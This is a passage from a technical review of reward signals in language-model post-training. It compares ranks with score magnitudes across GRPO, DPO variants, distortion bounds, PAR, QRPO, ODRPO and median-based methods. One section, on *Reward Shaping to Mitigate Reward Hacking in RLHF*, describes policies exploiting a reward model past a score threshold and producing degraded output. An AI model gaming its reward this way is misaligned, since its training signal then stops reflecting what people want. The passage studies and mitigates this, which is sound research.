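If training could improve every prompt separately and without limit, the best model would give the top-ranked response to each one. In the example, it would combine A's medical answer with B's two better-written ones, and the rankings alone would be enough to identify these responses. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) gives a formal version of this result. Two reward functions that rank responses in the same order lead to the same policies if the policies are deterministic and nothing holds them near a reference model. This is generally no longer true when training pulls the policy towards a reference model.

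Real training involves trade-offs, partly because one set of parameters serves all prompts. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on recorded comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27 per cent of the examples ended higher than it began.

A KL penalty forces trade-offs even on a model of unlimited capacity. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give the better or the worse answer on each of the three prompts, and the penalty strength β is 1. With the true values as scores, the optimal policy almost always gives the sound medical answer, but it raises the probability of each better-written answer only from 50 to 55 per cent. If every win counted the same, training would divide the same total KL divergence evenly among the prompts. Each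 better answer would then have a probability of 83 per cent, so the policy would still make the medical error in 17 per cent of its responses to the medical prompt.

The argument counts against GRPO too. When half of a group gives the better answer and half the worse, GRPO's advantages are 1 and −1 whether the gap between the answers is 100 or 0.2. Dr. GRPO's would be 50 and −50 in one case and 0.1 and −0.1 in the other. A second theorem by Whitfill and Slocum makes clear which changes to a reward are harmless. Two reward functions express the same preferences over models exactly when

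r′(x, y) = a · r(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0

Subtracting a group's mean is harmless because the constant b(x) may differ between prompts. But dividing by each group's standard deviation violates the requirement that the factor a be the same for every prompt. Anyone persuaded by the theorem therefore has a reason to prefer Dr. GRPO to GRPO, as well as GRPO to ranks.

Magnitudes can also matter within a single prompt, when frequent small gains come with a rare disaster. Suppose a policy can answer in a bold or a cautious style. Cautious answers are worth 0. Bold answers are worth 0.2, except that one in a hundred is a disaster worth −100. The bold style therefore averages −0.80, and training should discourage it. The table gives the sum of the bold answers' advantages in a group with four answers in each style. A positive sum makes the bold style more common.

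| Signal | Group without a disaster | Group with one disaster | Average over all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 0.4 | −49.7 | −1.6 |
| GRPO | 4.0 | −1.5 | 3.8 |
| Even ranks, ties averaged | 4.6 | 2.3 | 4.5 |

GRPO and ranks both promote the style that is worse on average. Ranks do so even in a group that contains the disaster, because the three ordinary bold answers still take the top places. Only Dr. GRPO moves the policy toward the better style, and it relies on rare updates more than a hundred times larger than the usual ones. A single mistaken score of −100 would cause an update just as large.

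### Asking people what an improvement is worth

Keeping magnitudes helps only if they measure the right thing. They usually come from a reward model trained on comparisons, whose score gaps reflect how often people would choose one response over the other. Whitfill and Slocum object that this frequency is a poor guide to importance. Nearly everyone prefers correct spelling to an obvious error and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives both improvements the same large gap. If Whitfill and Slocum are right, dropping GRPO's division would not be enough, because the scores themselves would measure how widely people agree on an improvement rather than how much it matters.

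They also object that preference datasets usually contain only one comparison per pair. Their third objection, which is weaker, is to the Bradley–Terry model. They find that people's stated values cluster more tightly than a logistic distribution would, and count this against the model. But the model describes the chance of each choice for a given pair, and doesn't restrict how gaps are distributed across pairs.

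Whitfill and Slocum take their alternative from experimental economics. A labeller picks the better response and then states the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Unlike points on a rating scale, amounts of money have meaningful ratios: $5 is worth five times as much as $1, at least if the value of an extra dollar stays constant. Dividing each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation puts different people on a common scale. Some labels use a reference improvement with a value of 1 as the unit instead of money. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with accurate amounts for every prompt and every pair of responses, maximizing the resulting reward selects the most preferred feasible model.

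Five labellers made over 25,000 such judgments on responses from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. One labeller put a value of 6.34 on getting a proper list of data structures instead of just a spreadsheet error message. Two acceptable explanations of the term "nuclear family" were judged to differ in value by 0.13. Labellers estimated that stating an amount added 6 to 10 per cent to the time each example took.

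Researchers have mostly avoided numerical feedback because people give noisy numbers, use scales differently and find the task tiring. Whitfill and Slocum reply that their labellers still compare two responses, and that they express the difference in money, a scale everyone knows. To show that the amounts contain more than noise, they trained one model on the amounts and another on the order alone, then compared each model's implied score gaps with amounts not used in training. Training on amounts reduced the squared error by 55.92 per cent.

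That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model trained on amounts had learned by minimizing the same squared error and would have had an advantage even if the amounts had varied at random around a typical size. In a small separate check, different labellers agreed in about 67 per cent of cases, and every example in the training data had only one labeller. The paper doesn't report whether the same person would give a similar amount twice, which would be the most direct test of the objection. No one actually paid, although Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which stated and real payments were not very different.

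Another option is to ask raters to choose from a few grades of preference, such as slightly better or much better. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for training reward models on such ordered feedback. Grades are easier to give than amounts, but they don't show how many slight improvements are worth one large one.

### Training on amounts instead of wins

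DPO treats β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) as a response's score, so a response that the policy has made more likely than the reference model did has a positive score. Let Δ be the margin by which the preferred response outscores the other. DPO widens Δ with the logistic loss used for reward models. Whitfill and Slocum replace that loss with

(Δ − w)²

where w is the amount the labeller stated. They call the method cardinal direct preference optimization (CDPO) and compare it with DPO in three experiments.

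In the first experiment, the two candidate models differed on only three prompts, so a labeller could judge each as a whole. In 90.3 per cent of 401 cases, CDPO put more weight on a model that the labeller liked at least as much as the other, compared with 83.3 per cent for DPO. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, of which CDPO got 92 per cent right and DPO 33 per cent. This experiment is the closest test of the theorem and supports it, though order alone usually led to the right model. Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several designs and expanded this one after promising results, so the true difference may be smaller.

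The second experiment used a reward model instead of people to label the pairs. Both methods trained a 7-billion-parameter language model, CDPO on the exact gaps between the reward model's scores and DPO only on the signs of those gaps. CDPO's gain in mean reward over the starting model was 50 per cent larger than DPO's, and CDPO did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. Its advantage came mainly from pairs with large gaps. The labels contained no errors, so the experiment doesn't show how well CDPO works when the gaps are noisy.

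The third experiment used the human amounts. The table gives the share of held-out pairs in which the trained policy gave the preferred response the higher implied score, first with DPO and then with CDPO.

| Measure | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 (main run) | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs count equally | 50.0% → 65.0% | 51.1% → 51.6% | 34.0% → 34.0% |
| Weighted by stated amount | 47.2% → 75.6% | 52.8% → 56.7% | 22.8% → 28.2% |
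| Weighted by importance, as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.7% → 65.6% | 46.0% → 49.0% | 24.8% → 26.9% |

CDPO did better in eight of the nine comparisons and tied in the other, and it gained most when important pairs counted for more. In the main run, it was also better than DPO on pairs that differed in substance (47.2 per cent against 44.8) and worse on pairs that differed in style (55.6 against 66.7). One would expect this pattern if magnitudes steer training towards what matters.

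The absolute figures are poor, however. Random guessing would give 50 per cent, and none of DPO's figures is much better than that. At the highest β, both methods order about two thirds of pairs wrongly, which suggests a problem with the training or the measurement. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4, CDPO won 5.9 per cent of the time and DPO 3.8 per cent. The two methods also differ in both their loss functions and their data. The paper doesn't include a run that uses the squared loss with the same amount for every pair, which would have separated the effects of the loss and the data.

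### How much can order cost?

Two other papers quantify the loss using distortion, a measure from voting theory. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any feasible policy could achieve to the average value of the policy a method produces. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means the method may achieve only a third of the best possible average value.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, treat prompts as voters and answering strategies as candidates. They assume that a language model has learned m strategies before post-training, and that post-training only changes which strategy it uses for which prompts. They also assume that the language model cannot tell every prompt apart, so many prompts have to share a strategy.

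A small version of their example has three prompts that the policy cannot distinguish. Strategy A is worth 1, 1 and 0 on them, strategy B is worth 0, 0 and 1, and strategy C is worth 0.9 on each. C is best overall, with a total of 2.7 against 2 for A and 1 for B, but it never comes first on any single prompt. The Borda count, a voting rule that here gives a strategy one point for every rival it beats on each prompt, puts A ahead of C by 4 points to 3.

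GOPO's evenly spaced advantages are Borda points on a different scale. If each strategy gives one response to each prompt, these advantages add up to 2 for A, 0 for C and −2 for B, so the policy moves towards A. GRPO's advantages add up to 0.2 for A, 1.8 for C and −2.0 for B, so the policy moves mainly towards C. The spacing between rewards within a group, which GRPO keeps and ranking removes, is enough to find the better strategy here.

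Zhao and colleagues prove that the problem affects every algorithm that uses only comparisons. For any starting model, there is an objective on which the distortion grows at least in proportion to √m. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons collected during training and when the values of the strategies add up to 1 on every prompt. The result requires far more possible prompts than strategies or internal representations.

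Zhao and colleagues also consider comparisons with errors. If the chance of preferring one response to another is the first response's value divided by the sum of both values, distortion can grow in proportion to m. Such choices depend only on the ratio of the values, so a prompt with values of 0.9 and 0.3 produces the same data as one with 0.09 and 0.03. The result does not carry over to the usual Bradley–Terry formula for reward models, in which choices depend on differences between values. Earlier work proved that comparisons can be sufficient under that formula. Zhao and colleagues answer that nobody can verify that human errors follow it.

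A practical example is backtracking, where a model stops to question and correct its own reasoning. Backtracking helps on hard problems but lengthens answers to easy ones, so it resembles strategy C. In one experiment, Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human labeller, compared two correct answers to each of 50 questions, one that backtracked and one that didn't. It preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. This shows how comparisons can discourage a useful habit, though an evaluator that gave scores might well mark backtracking down too, and the experiment did not test one.

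The remedy may require little extra labelling. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting result in which asking a number of cardinal questions proportional to (log m)² keeps distortion below a constant. In practice, labellers might flag especially bad responses or say how strong a particular preference is.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, locate the loss elsewhere. Their voters are users with different tastes, and they assume that training can optimize each prompt separately, so trade-offs between prompts play no part. Each user assigns every response a value u from 0 to 1 and chooses between two responses with errors:

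P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (u_a − u_b)))

The constant k measures how reliably users choose the response they value more. If a user would pick the worst possible response over the best in 1 per cent of comparisons, k is about 4.6.

Even with infinitely many users, if each contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

which is 2.34 for k = 4.6. The reason is that the logistic curve flattens out, so a strong preference changes a user's choices by less than its size would warrant. Suppose 2.3 per cent of users value response a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and every other response at 0.01. Every comparison then comes out even across the population, and no method can identify a from the data. Yet a's average value is 2.34 times that of any other response.

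The table collects the bounds from both papers.

| Assumptions and method | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues: exact comparisons, any method | At least proportional to √m |
| Zhao and colleagues: choices depend on ratios of values, any method | At least proportional to m |
| Gölz and colleagues: one comparison per user, any method | At least about k/2 for large k |
| Gölz and colleagues: reward model or DPO, no KL limit | At least about k, at most proportional to k² |
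| Gölz and colleagues: reward model or DPO, with a KL limit | Can grow exponentially with k |
| Gölz and colleagues: Nash learning, with or without a KL limit | About k/2 for large k |

Nash learning from human feedback, the method in the last row, looks for a policy that no other policy within the same KL limit would beat on average in comparisons, without fitting a score to each response. This complicates the case for magnitudes. Comparisons lose information about how strongly people feel, but a method that turns them into scores and maximizes those scores has a worse guarantee than one that works directly with win rates. The exponential result for reward models depends on the compared responses being a very different mix from those the reference model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two mixes match.

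Asking each user for several comparisons provides more information, but not always enough. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) constructs two populations that are indistinguishable from a fixed number of repeated comparisons per user, even though one gets more average value from model A and the other from model B. However, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that a method that can't identify the best response may still find one that is nearly as good. Gölz and colleagues themselves consider 2.34 a reasonable worst-case guarantee.

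### Failed answers that beat their peers

Ranks and standardized scores also discard the overall level of a group's scores, so the best of several bad answers can earn as much credit as the best of several good ones. *GRRM* notes this weakness in relative judging of translations. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines it in GRPO, on tasks where answers are objectively right or wrong but the reward has several grades.

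If a group has rewards of −2, −2, −2 and −1, and any negative reward means failure, the mean is −1.75 and GRPO gives the last answer an advantage of 1.73. The update makes this wrong answer more likely because the other three were worse. Evenly spaced ranks do this in every group of failures, since they always give the top half positive advantages. In one representative GRPO batch, 18 per cent of the responses were failures with a positive advantage.

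The remedy is to stop the baseline from falling below a pass mark:

baseline = max(pass mark, group mean)

With a pass mark of 0 and no division by the standard deviation, the four advantages in the example become −2, −2, −2 and −1. Every failure becomes less likely, and the probability of the worst ones falls fastest. Once a group's mean is above the pass mark, good answers are compared with each other, as they are under GRPO.

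Garg and colleagues tested this by training 8-billion-parameter models to check other models' answers. Each model was given a question with two candidate answers and output a confidence rating for each. The first results come from training on coding questions where exactly one candidate was right. A problem counts as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. The fixed baseline always uses the pass mark, even when the group mean is higher.

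| Test | GRPO | Fixed baseline | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, first candidate right | 87.1 | 80.2 | 83.2 |
| Code, second candidate right | 86.3 | 89.5 | 86.3 |
| Code, both wrong | 50.0 | 64.0 | 56.0 |
| Code, both right | 89.6 | 93.7 | 95.8 |
| Mathematics, first candidate right | 79.3 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Mathematics, second candidate right | 81.4 | 87.1 | 81.4 |

Results are mixed on the first two rows, which match the training task. On the four unfamiliar tests, the fixed baseline beats GRPO every time, and CoRPO beats GRPO three times and ties once. In later experiments, CoRPO learned hard coding problems more slowly than GRPO. It scored 75.6 against GRPO's 87.0 halfway through training and finished about level, at 80.9 against 81.7. On hard mathematics problems, which it had not trained on, CoRPO finished ahead by 81.2 to 78.8.

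Rewarding the least bad failure is not clearly a mistake in principle. If a policy can only fail on some prompt, making its milder failures more likely raises the expected reward. With enough samples, using a fixed pass mark as the baseline gives the same expected update direction as using the average reward, because a constant baseline cancels out. The benefit of the fixed baseline must therefore come from how training behaves with small groups and limited steps. Garg and colleagues suggest that discouraging failures, without immediately promoting the best of them, keeps the policy exploring for longer.

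Using a pass mark requires a score that means the same thing on every prompt, but the gaps between scores don't have to be accurate. An automatic checker provides such a score, but a reward model trained only on comparisons may not.

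## The case for bounding or coarsening magnitudes

Ranking gets rid of unreliable gaps between scores by discarding all the gaps. A narrower remedy is to limit extreme scores and leave moderate ones mostly unchanged. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, because they find that a reward model has a threshold above which a higher score no longer indicates a better response. In their runs with a 2-billion-parameter model, higher scores went with better responses until the average score passed about 6, when several policies began to deteriorate.

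### A sigmoid around a reference response

Fu and colleagues propose two rules for the reward used in training. It should have limits, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off slowly. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), follows both. The reference model writes a response to the same prompt, the reward model scores both responses, and the policy's response earns

reward = σ(r − r_ref)

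where σ is again the logistic function, or sigmoid. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this is the probability that a person would prefer the policy's response to the reference response. At the start of training the typical lead over the reference is 0, where the curve is steepest. Going from a lead of 0 to a lead of 1 raises the reward by 0.23, but going from 4 to 5 raises it by only 0.01.

The sigmoid's slope is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is also the information a comparison gives about the score gap. PAR therefore weights changes in a score in proportion to how informative comparisons are about them. This is a better argument for the sigmoid than one from Fu and colleagues, who claim to prove that it makes the update less noisy than any other curve of its kind, even though the flatter curve σ(z/2) does better by the proof's own measure.

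In their main comparison, they trained Gemma2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, for one pass through about 33,000 prompts. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO. The reward model picked the preferred response in about 70 per cent of held-out pairs. After training, another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each policy's answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions.

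Four of the alternatives to PAR also transform the score. Standardizing subtracts a running mean and divides by a running standard deviation. Clipping limits scores to a band around the running mean. Min-max rescaling maps the lowest score so far to 0 and the highest to 1. The log-sigmoid method subtracts the 85th percentile of the reference model's response scores, then takes the logarithm of the sigmoid of the result.

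| Reward | Win rate after one pass | Same, adjusted for length | Adjusted win rate of best checkpoint | Average length after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unshaped | 0.37% | 0.10% | 70.48% | 2,008 |
| Standardized | 0.12% | 0.03% | 69.88% | 3,183 |
| Clipped | 0% | 0% | 70.55% | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid | 53.79% | 47.56% | 72.24% | 1,556 |
| Min-max | 70.93% | 66.98% | 68.95% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 75.37% | 70.81% | 69.43% | 1,207 |

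The policies differ greatly after one pass. Asked for presentation slides about chips in aerospace, the policy trained on unshaped scores wrote about "captivating cosmic threads" and "celestial gardens". But the best checkpoints are all about equally good, and PAR's is slightly worse than the unshaped one. PAR's benefit was that it gave the developer much longer to stop training before the model went bad, which is useful because the reward model's own score doesn't show when that happens.

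PAR worked as well with one reference response per prompt as with ten. Applying the sigmoid to the raw score, without a reference, worked much worse. This may be because a reward model's scores include an arbitrary constant, which could put every raw score for some prompts on the flat part of the sigmoid.

Limiting magnitudes has a drawback when an extreme score is correct. In the earlier example, the bold style is worth 0.2 except for one answer in a hundred worth −100. If the reference is a cautious answer worth 0, PAR gives bold answers an average reward of 0.544 and cautious ones 0.5, so it promotes the style that is worse on average. With the same reference, the log-sigmoid gives −1.59 and −0.69, so it discourages the bold style. This is because it limits only high scores, and the −100 keeps nearly its full weight. In the comparison above, though, the log-sigmoid did worse than PAR by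 the end of the pass.

### Why clipping failed and min-max rescaling did not

Clipping also limits rewards, yet it failed completely, possibly because its limits moved. As the policy learned to score higher, the running mean rose and the limits rose with it, so the policy could always earn more by raising its scores further. PAR measures rewards against a fixed model, so its upper limit doesn't move.

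The min-max result complicates this explanation because its limits also move, with the upper limit rising whenever the policy reaches a new highest score. At any one moment, min-max rescaling is linear, so it doesn't shrink an extreme score relative to the others. It does shrink all scores relative to the KL penalty, which PPO subtracts from the reward token by token. If the scores so far span 20 points, a one-point lead becomes 0.05, as if β were 20 times larger. That span can only grow, whereas clipping leaves score differences within its band unchanged.

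A relatively stronger KL penalty may therefore explain part of the apparent benefit of bounding, but is unlikely to explain all of it. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, Fu and colleagues got about the same reward-model scores as with PAR, but a lower win rate. During a second pass of training, the win rate fell under min-max rescaling but stayed high under PAR.

### The critic

PPO takes its baseline from a critic, a second network that estimates, after each token, how much reward is still to come. A token's advantage depends on how much better the outcome was than the critic's estimate. Training minimizes the squared error of these estimates, so one estimate that is off by 10 counts as much as a hundred that are off by 1. If the policy's scores suddenly rise, the critic's estimates are too low at first, and their errors affect every token's advantage.

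PAR makes the critic's task easier. Apart from the KL term, the total reward the critic has to predict lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 0.25. Fu and colleagues report that the critic's loss was smaller and steadier under PAR.

GRPO has no critic, and it already removes the scale of each group's scores. When Fu and colleagues compared PAR with unshaped rewards on four base models and four algorithms, PAR helped most where a critic's estimates had become unstable. It helped less under GRPO, and not at all on Qwen3-4B-Base. In a GRPO run on Gemma2-2B, PAR did slightly better than the unshaped score for a while, and the linear methods made almost no difference because GRPO's normalization cancels them. PAR could not help an online form of DPO in which the reward model picks the better of two new responses, because no increasing transformation changes which response scores higher.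 The large effects in the table are therefore evidence about PPO, and they give little reason to expect similar gains in training without a critic.

### Quantiles of the reference model's scores

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, also compare each response with the reference model's, but they replace the score with a quantile:

q(x, y) = share of the reference model's responses to x that score no higher than y

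They wanted to train on stored responses one at a time, without arranging them in pairs as DPO does. The obstacle is the normalizing constant in the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over everything the reference model might write. Nobody can calculate that average directly, and sampling is hopeless because rare high scores dominate it. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and β is 0.1, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. DPO avoids the problem by comparing two responses to the same prompt, which makes Z(x) cancel.

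With quantiles, the constant becomes known. A tenth of the reference model's responses are in its top tenth, a tenth in the next, and so on, so q is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the original scores looked like. (This assumes that ties are rare.) The average is then an ordinary integral:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(u/β) du = β · (exp(1/β) − 1)

It is the same for every prompt. Taking logarithms of the formula for the best policy gives

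β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = q(x, y) − β · log Z

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) trains the policy to minimize the squared difference between the left and right sides. With β = 0.1, Z is about 2,203 and β · log Z is 0.77, so a response becomes more likely only if it beats 77 per cent of the reference model's responses. The target for a median response is 7 per cent of its former probability, and the target for the best response is about ten times its former probability, the most this bounded reward allows.

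Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four methods and chose the best by their scores on separate validation prompts. SimPO, like DPO, learns only which of two responses is better, but it scores them by average log-probability per token. REBEL learns a cardinal signal, the size of the gap between two rewards. The chat figures are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the coding figures are average pass rates on LeetCode problems.

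| Model and task | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, chat (Magpie-Air data) | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, chat (UltraFeedback data) | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, chat (Magpie-Air data) | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, chat (UltraFeedback data) | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |
| Llama 8B, coding | 30.2 | 22.3 | 26.1 | 32.7 |

QRPO scores best or ties for best in every row, though its lead on Mistral is negligible. Without the adjustment for length, Mistral scores lower with QRPO than with DPO on both datasets, and lower than with SimPO on Magpie-Air.

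QRPO judges each response on its own, but its quantiles depend only on the order of the scores. Taking the logarithm of every score, or applying any other strictly increasing transformation, would leave them unchanged. Matrenok and colleagues nevertheless present the results as a success for absolute rewards. The quantiles they used in training were even coarser. On Magpie-Air they used one reference response per prompt, so q could only be 0 or 1, which is a sign-only signal with the reference response as the baseline. On UltraFeedback they used three, which allows four values. Averaged over many similar prompts, these coarse signals still approximate the true quantile. QRPO beat REBEL in all five rows, even though REBEL received the full gaps. The two methods also have different loss functions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of magnitudes.

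Among the best Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, those trained with DPO and SimPO favoured longer responses, while those trained with QRPO and REBEL did not. Matrenok and colleagues suggest that the reward model's correction for length is lost when its scores are converted to binary preferences. However, the QRPO model in that comparison was also trained on a binary signal, which casts doubt on this explanation.

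Results improved steadily with more reference responses when the training responses came from the reference model itself. If a stronger model wrote the training responses, one or three reference responses were enough, because most training responses already beat nearly everything the reference model wrote.

### A fixed reference or the current group

A quantile and a within-group rank both discard the gaps between reward scores, but they behave differently as the policy improves. Suppose a policy's eight responses to a prompt now each beat between 93 and 99 per cent of the reference model's. Their quantiles differ by at most 0.06, but GOPO would still spread their advantages from −2 to 2, as it did at the start of training. Using the quantiles as rewards in GRPO would also remove this distinction, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which spreads the quantiles out again.

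If all eight responses in a group are worse than most of what QRPO's fixed reference model writes, they all get low quantiles and QRPO makes them all less likely, whereas ranking them against each other always makes the top half more likely. This partly answers Garg and colleagues' objection to rewarding the least bad failure, but not on prompts where the reference model nearly always fails too, because a failure can then have a high quantile. A response that beats everything the reference model wrote has a quantile of 1, and further improvement can't raise it.

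Quantiles treat pass-or-fail rewards oddly. If the reference model solves a problem with probability p, a right answer has a quantile of 1 and a wrong one has a quantile of 1 − p, so the difference between them is p. On a problem that the reference model solves one time in twenty, being right is worth only 0.05. GRPO does the opposite and gives a rare success its largest advantage. (The constant Z also changes in this case, and Matrenok and colleagues give a separate formula for rewards with few possible values.)

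### Splitting a rating into thresholds

A language model acting as judge often scores a response with a whole number from 1 to 10, and it may not give the same response the same number twice. In *ODRPO*, Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rate eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and repeated this sixteen times. The median agreement among the sixteen resulting rankings was 0.61, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). For some responses, the standard deviation of the repeated ratings was about 4.5 points. This evidence counts against relying on the order of scores as well as the gaps between them, because much of the disagreement was about which response was better.

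Their method, ODRPO, turns a rating into a series of yes-or-no questions: is it at least 2, at least 3, and so on up to 10? For each threshold k, let μ_k be the share of the group that reaches it. ODRPO normalizes the answers to each question separately, as GRPO would, and adds up the results:

Aᵢ = Σₖ (1[rᵢ ≥ k] − μ_k) / √(μ_k · (1 − μ_k))

The bracket 1[rᵢ ≥ k] is 1 if the response reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. Thresholds that all or none of the group's responses reach contribute nothing. Without the division, the sum would be the rating minus the group's mean rating, which is Dr. GRPO's advantage, so the method's effect comes entirely from giving each threshold its own divisor.

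Suppose a judge should rate a group of responses 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7, but mistakenly gives the last one 10. Under GRPO, the larger standard deviation shrinks the difference in advantage between the responses rated 3 and 6 from 2.45 to 1.50. Under ODRPO, that difference stays at 7.15, because the mistake affects only the thresholds from 8 to 10. But the misrated response's lead over those rated 6 grows from 3.0 to 12.1. ODRPO therefore keeps an outlier from changing the differences among the other responses, while only the ends of the rating scale limit the outlier's advantage.

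Patel and colleagues also give more weight to thresholds that about half the group reaches. In one variant, they give less weight to thresholds below the group's median. Finally, they normalize the advantages across the whole batch.

ODRPO's improvements were small but fairly consistent. Averaged over three benchmarks of factual grounding, chat and instruction following, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 46.9 under GRPO to 48.1 with the median-based weights, and Qwen3-4B rose from 44.2 to 44.9. When the starting point was MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation, each model gained about 1.5 points. The weights mattered little, since ODRPO without them reached 47.8 on Qwen2.5-7B.

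It is less clear whether these gains come from resistance to noise. Patel and colleagues tried to reduce the noise by collecting up to 32 ratings of each response from the judge and using the most common one. ODRPO's lead over MaxRL on the chat benchmark grew from 4.0 points with one rating to more than 5 with 32, but it should have shrunk if ODRPO worked by limiting the effect of the judge's errors. The separate divisors apparently help for some other reason, perhaps because they give more weight to the highest ratings, which few responses reach.

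One possible reason is theoretical. When a reward has three or more levels, GRPO's expected update is not in general the gradient of any single objective, so training doesn't steadily climb towards a fixed goal. Patel and colleagues prove that ODRPO's update is the gradient of a single objective. In the limit of large groups, that objective is a sum over thresholds of arcsin(√P), where P is the policy's chance of reaching the threshold. However, their best-scoring version uses median-based weights and normalization across the batch, each of which breaks this property.

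### An outlier and the rest of its group

Another way to protect a group is to change its centre. The median baseline of *MC-GRPO* hardly moves even if almost half the scores are wrong, though it is noisier than the mean when scores follow a normal distribution. The method also replaces the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance from the group's median:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − median(r)) / (MAD(r) + ε)

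where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The trainer samples one extra response so that the group has an odd number. The middle response then has an advantage of zero, and the trainer leaves it out of the update.

The method is meant for small groups. *MC-GRPO* measured how often advantages had the wrong sign by comparing the sign of each advantage in a group of two, four or eight with its sign in a group of 128. Signs were wrong most often in the smallest groups, and less often with the median than with the mean. Deliberately flipping 5 per cent of the signs in groups of eight lowered final accuracy by about 4 per cent.

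On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, replacing the mean with the median raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 78.9 to 83.5 per cent with two training responses per prompt and from 81.3 to 84.0 with four. With eight, both methods scored about 84.5. Four other combinations of model and dataset gained between 1.4 and 4.6 points with two responses. The median method also samples one more response, but this was not the main cause of the gains, since a control that sampled the extra response and kept the mean reached 79.7 per cent with two and 80.4 with four.

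All these tests used automatic checks with only a few possible rewards, and the formula is fragile outside that setting. The earlier group of eight had seven scores from 1.0 to 1.6 and one of 9.0. If a ninth response scores 1.35, the median is 1.35 and the MAD is 0.15, so the response scored 9.0 gets an advantage of 51. A strict pass-or-fail reward causes a different problem, because more than half the responses in an odd-sized group share the same reward and the MAD is therefore zero. The majority then has no effect on the update, and the size of the minority's advantages depends on ε.

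Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, explain why a robust centre isn't enough. Suppose one score in a group moves further and further from the rest while the centre stays put. If the divisor also stays put, the outlier's advantage grows without limit, as it does with the MAD. If the divisor grows with the outlier, the outlier's advantage stays limited but the differences among all the other responses shrink to nothing, which is what happens under GRPO. Avoiding both requires limiting the outlier's distance from the centre before calculating the divisor. Their method passes each distance u through

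χ(u) = u / √(1 + (u/κ)²)

This leaves small distances almost unchanged and never exceeds κ. It then divides by the root mean square of the results.

The table applies these methods to the group containing the 9.0 score. PAR uses a reference response scored 1.3. The median column includes the ninth response. The bounded-distances column uses κ = 1 and takes the median as its centre, which is simpler than the centre used in the paper.

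| | GRPO | PAR, then GRPO | Median and MAD | Bounded distances | Even ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of the response scored 1.0 | −0.49 | −0.80 | −2.33 | −0.83 | −2.00 |
| Advantage of the response scored 1.6 | −0.26 | 0.07 | 1.67 | 0.61 | 1.43 |
| Advantage of the response scored 9.0 | 2.64 | 2.55 | 51.00 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| Difference between 1.0 and 1.6 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 4.00 | 1.44 | 3.43 |

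When a group contains an outlier, bounding the scores under GRPO mainly restores the differences among the other scores. It hardly lowers the outlier's advantage, which dividing by the standard deviation already limits. In a test on 5,000 saved groups of sixteen scores, Li and colleagues shifted one score by 16 standard deviations. Ordinary normalization preserved 3.5 per cent of the differences among the other scores, and the bounded version preserved 52 per cent.

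The effect on trained models was much smaller. Li and colleagues started from GSPO, a variant of GRPO that applies the clip to a whole response instead of to each token, and trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a learned reward model. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 38.9 per cent with GSPO alone and 39.9 with bounded rewards added. The gain came almost entirely from two benchmarks, and on one of them, AIME 2025, it was one problem out of 30. A separate change, which makes the clip less sensitive to individual tokens, raised the average to 41.1 on its own and to 42.9 with bounded rewards.

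## How much is lost when evaluator errors are random

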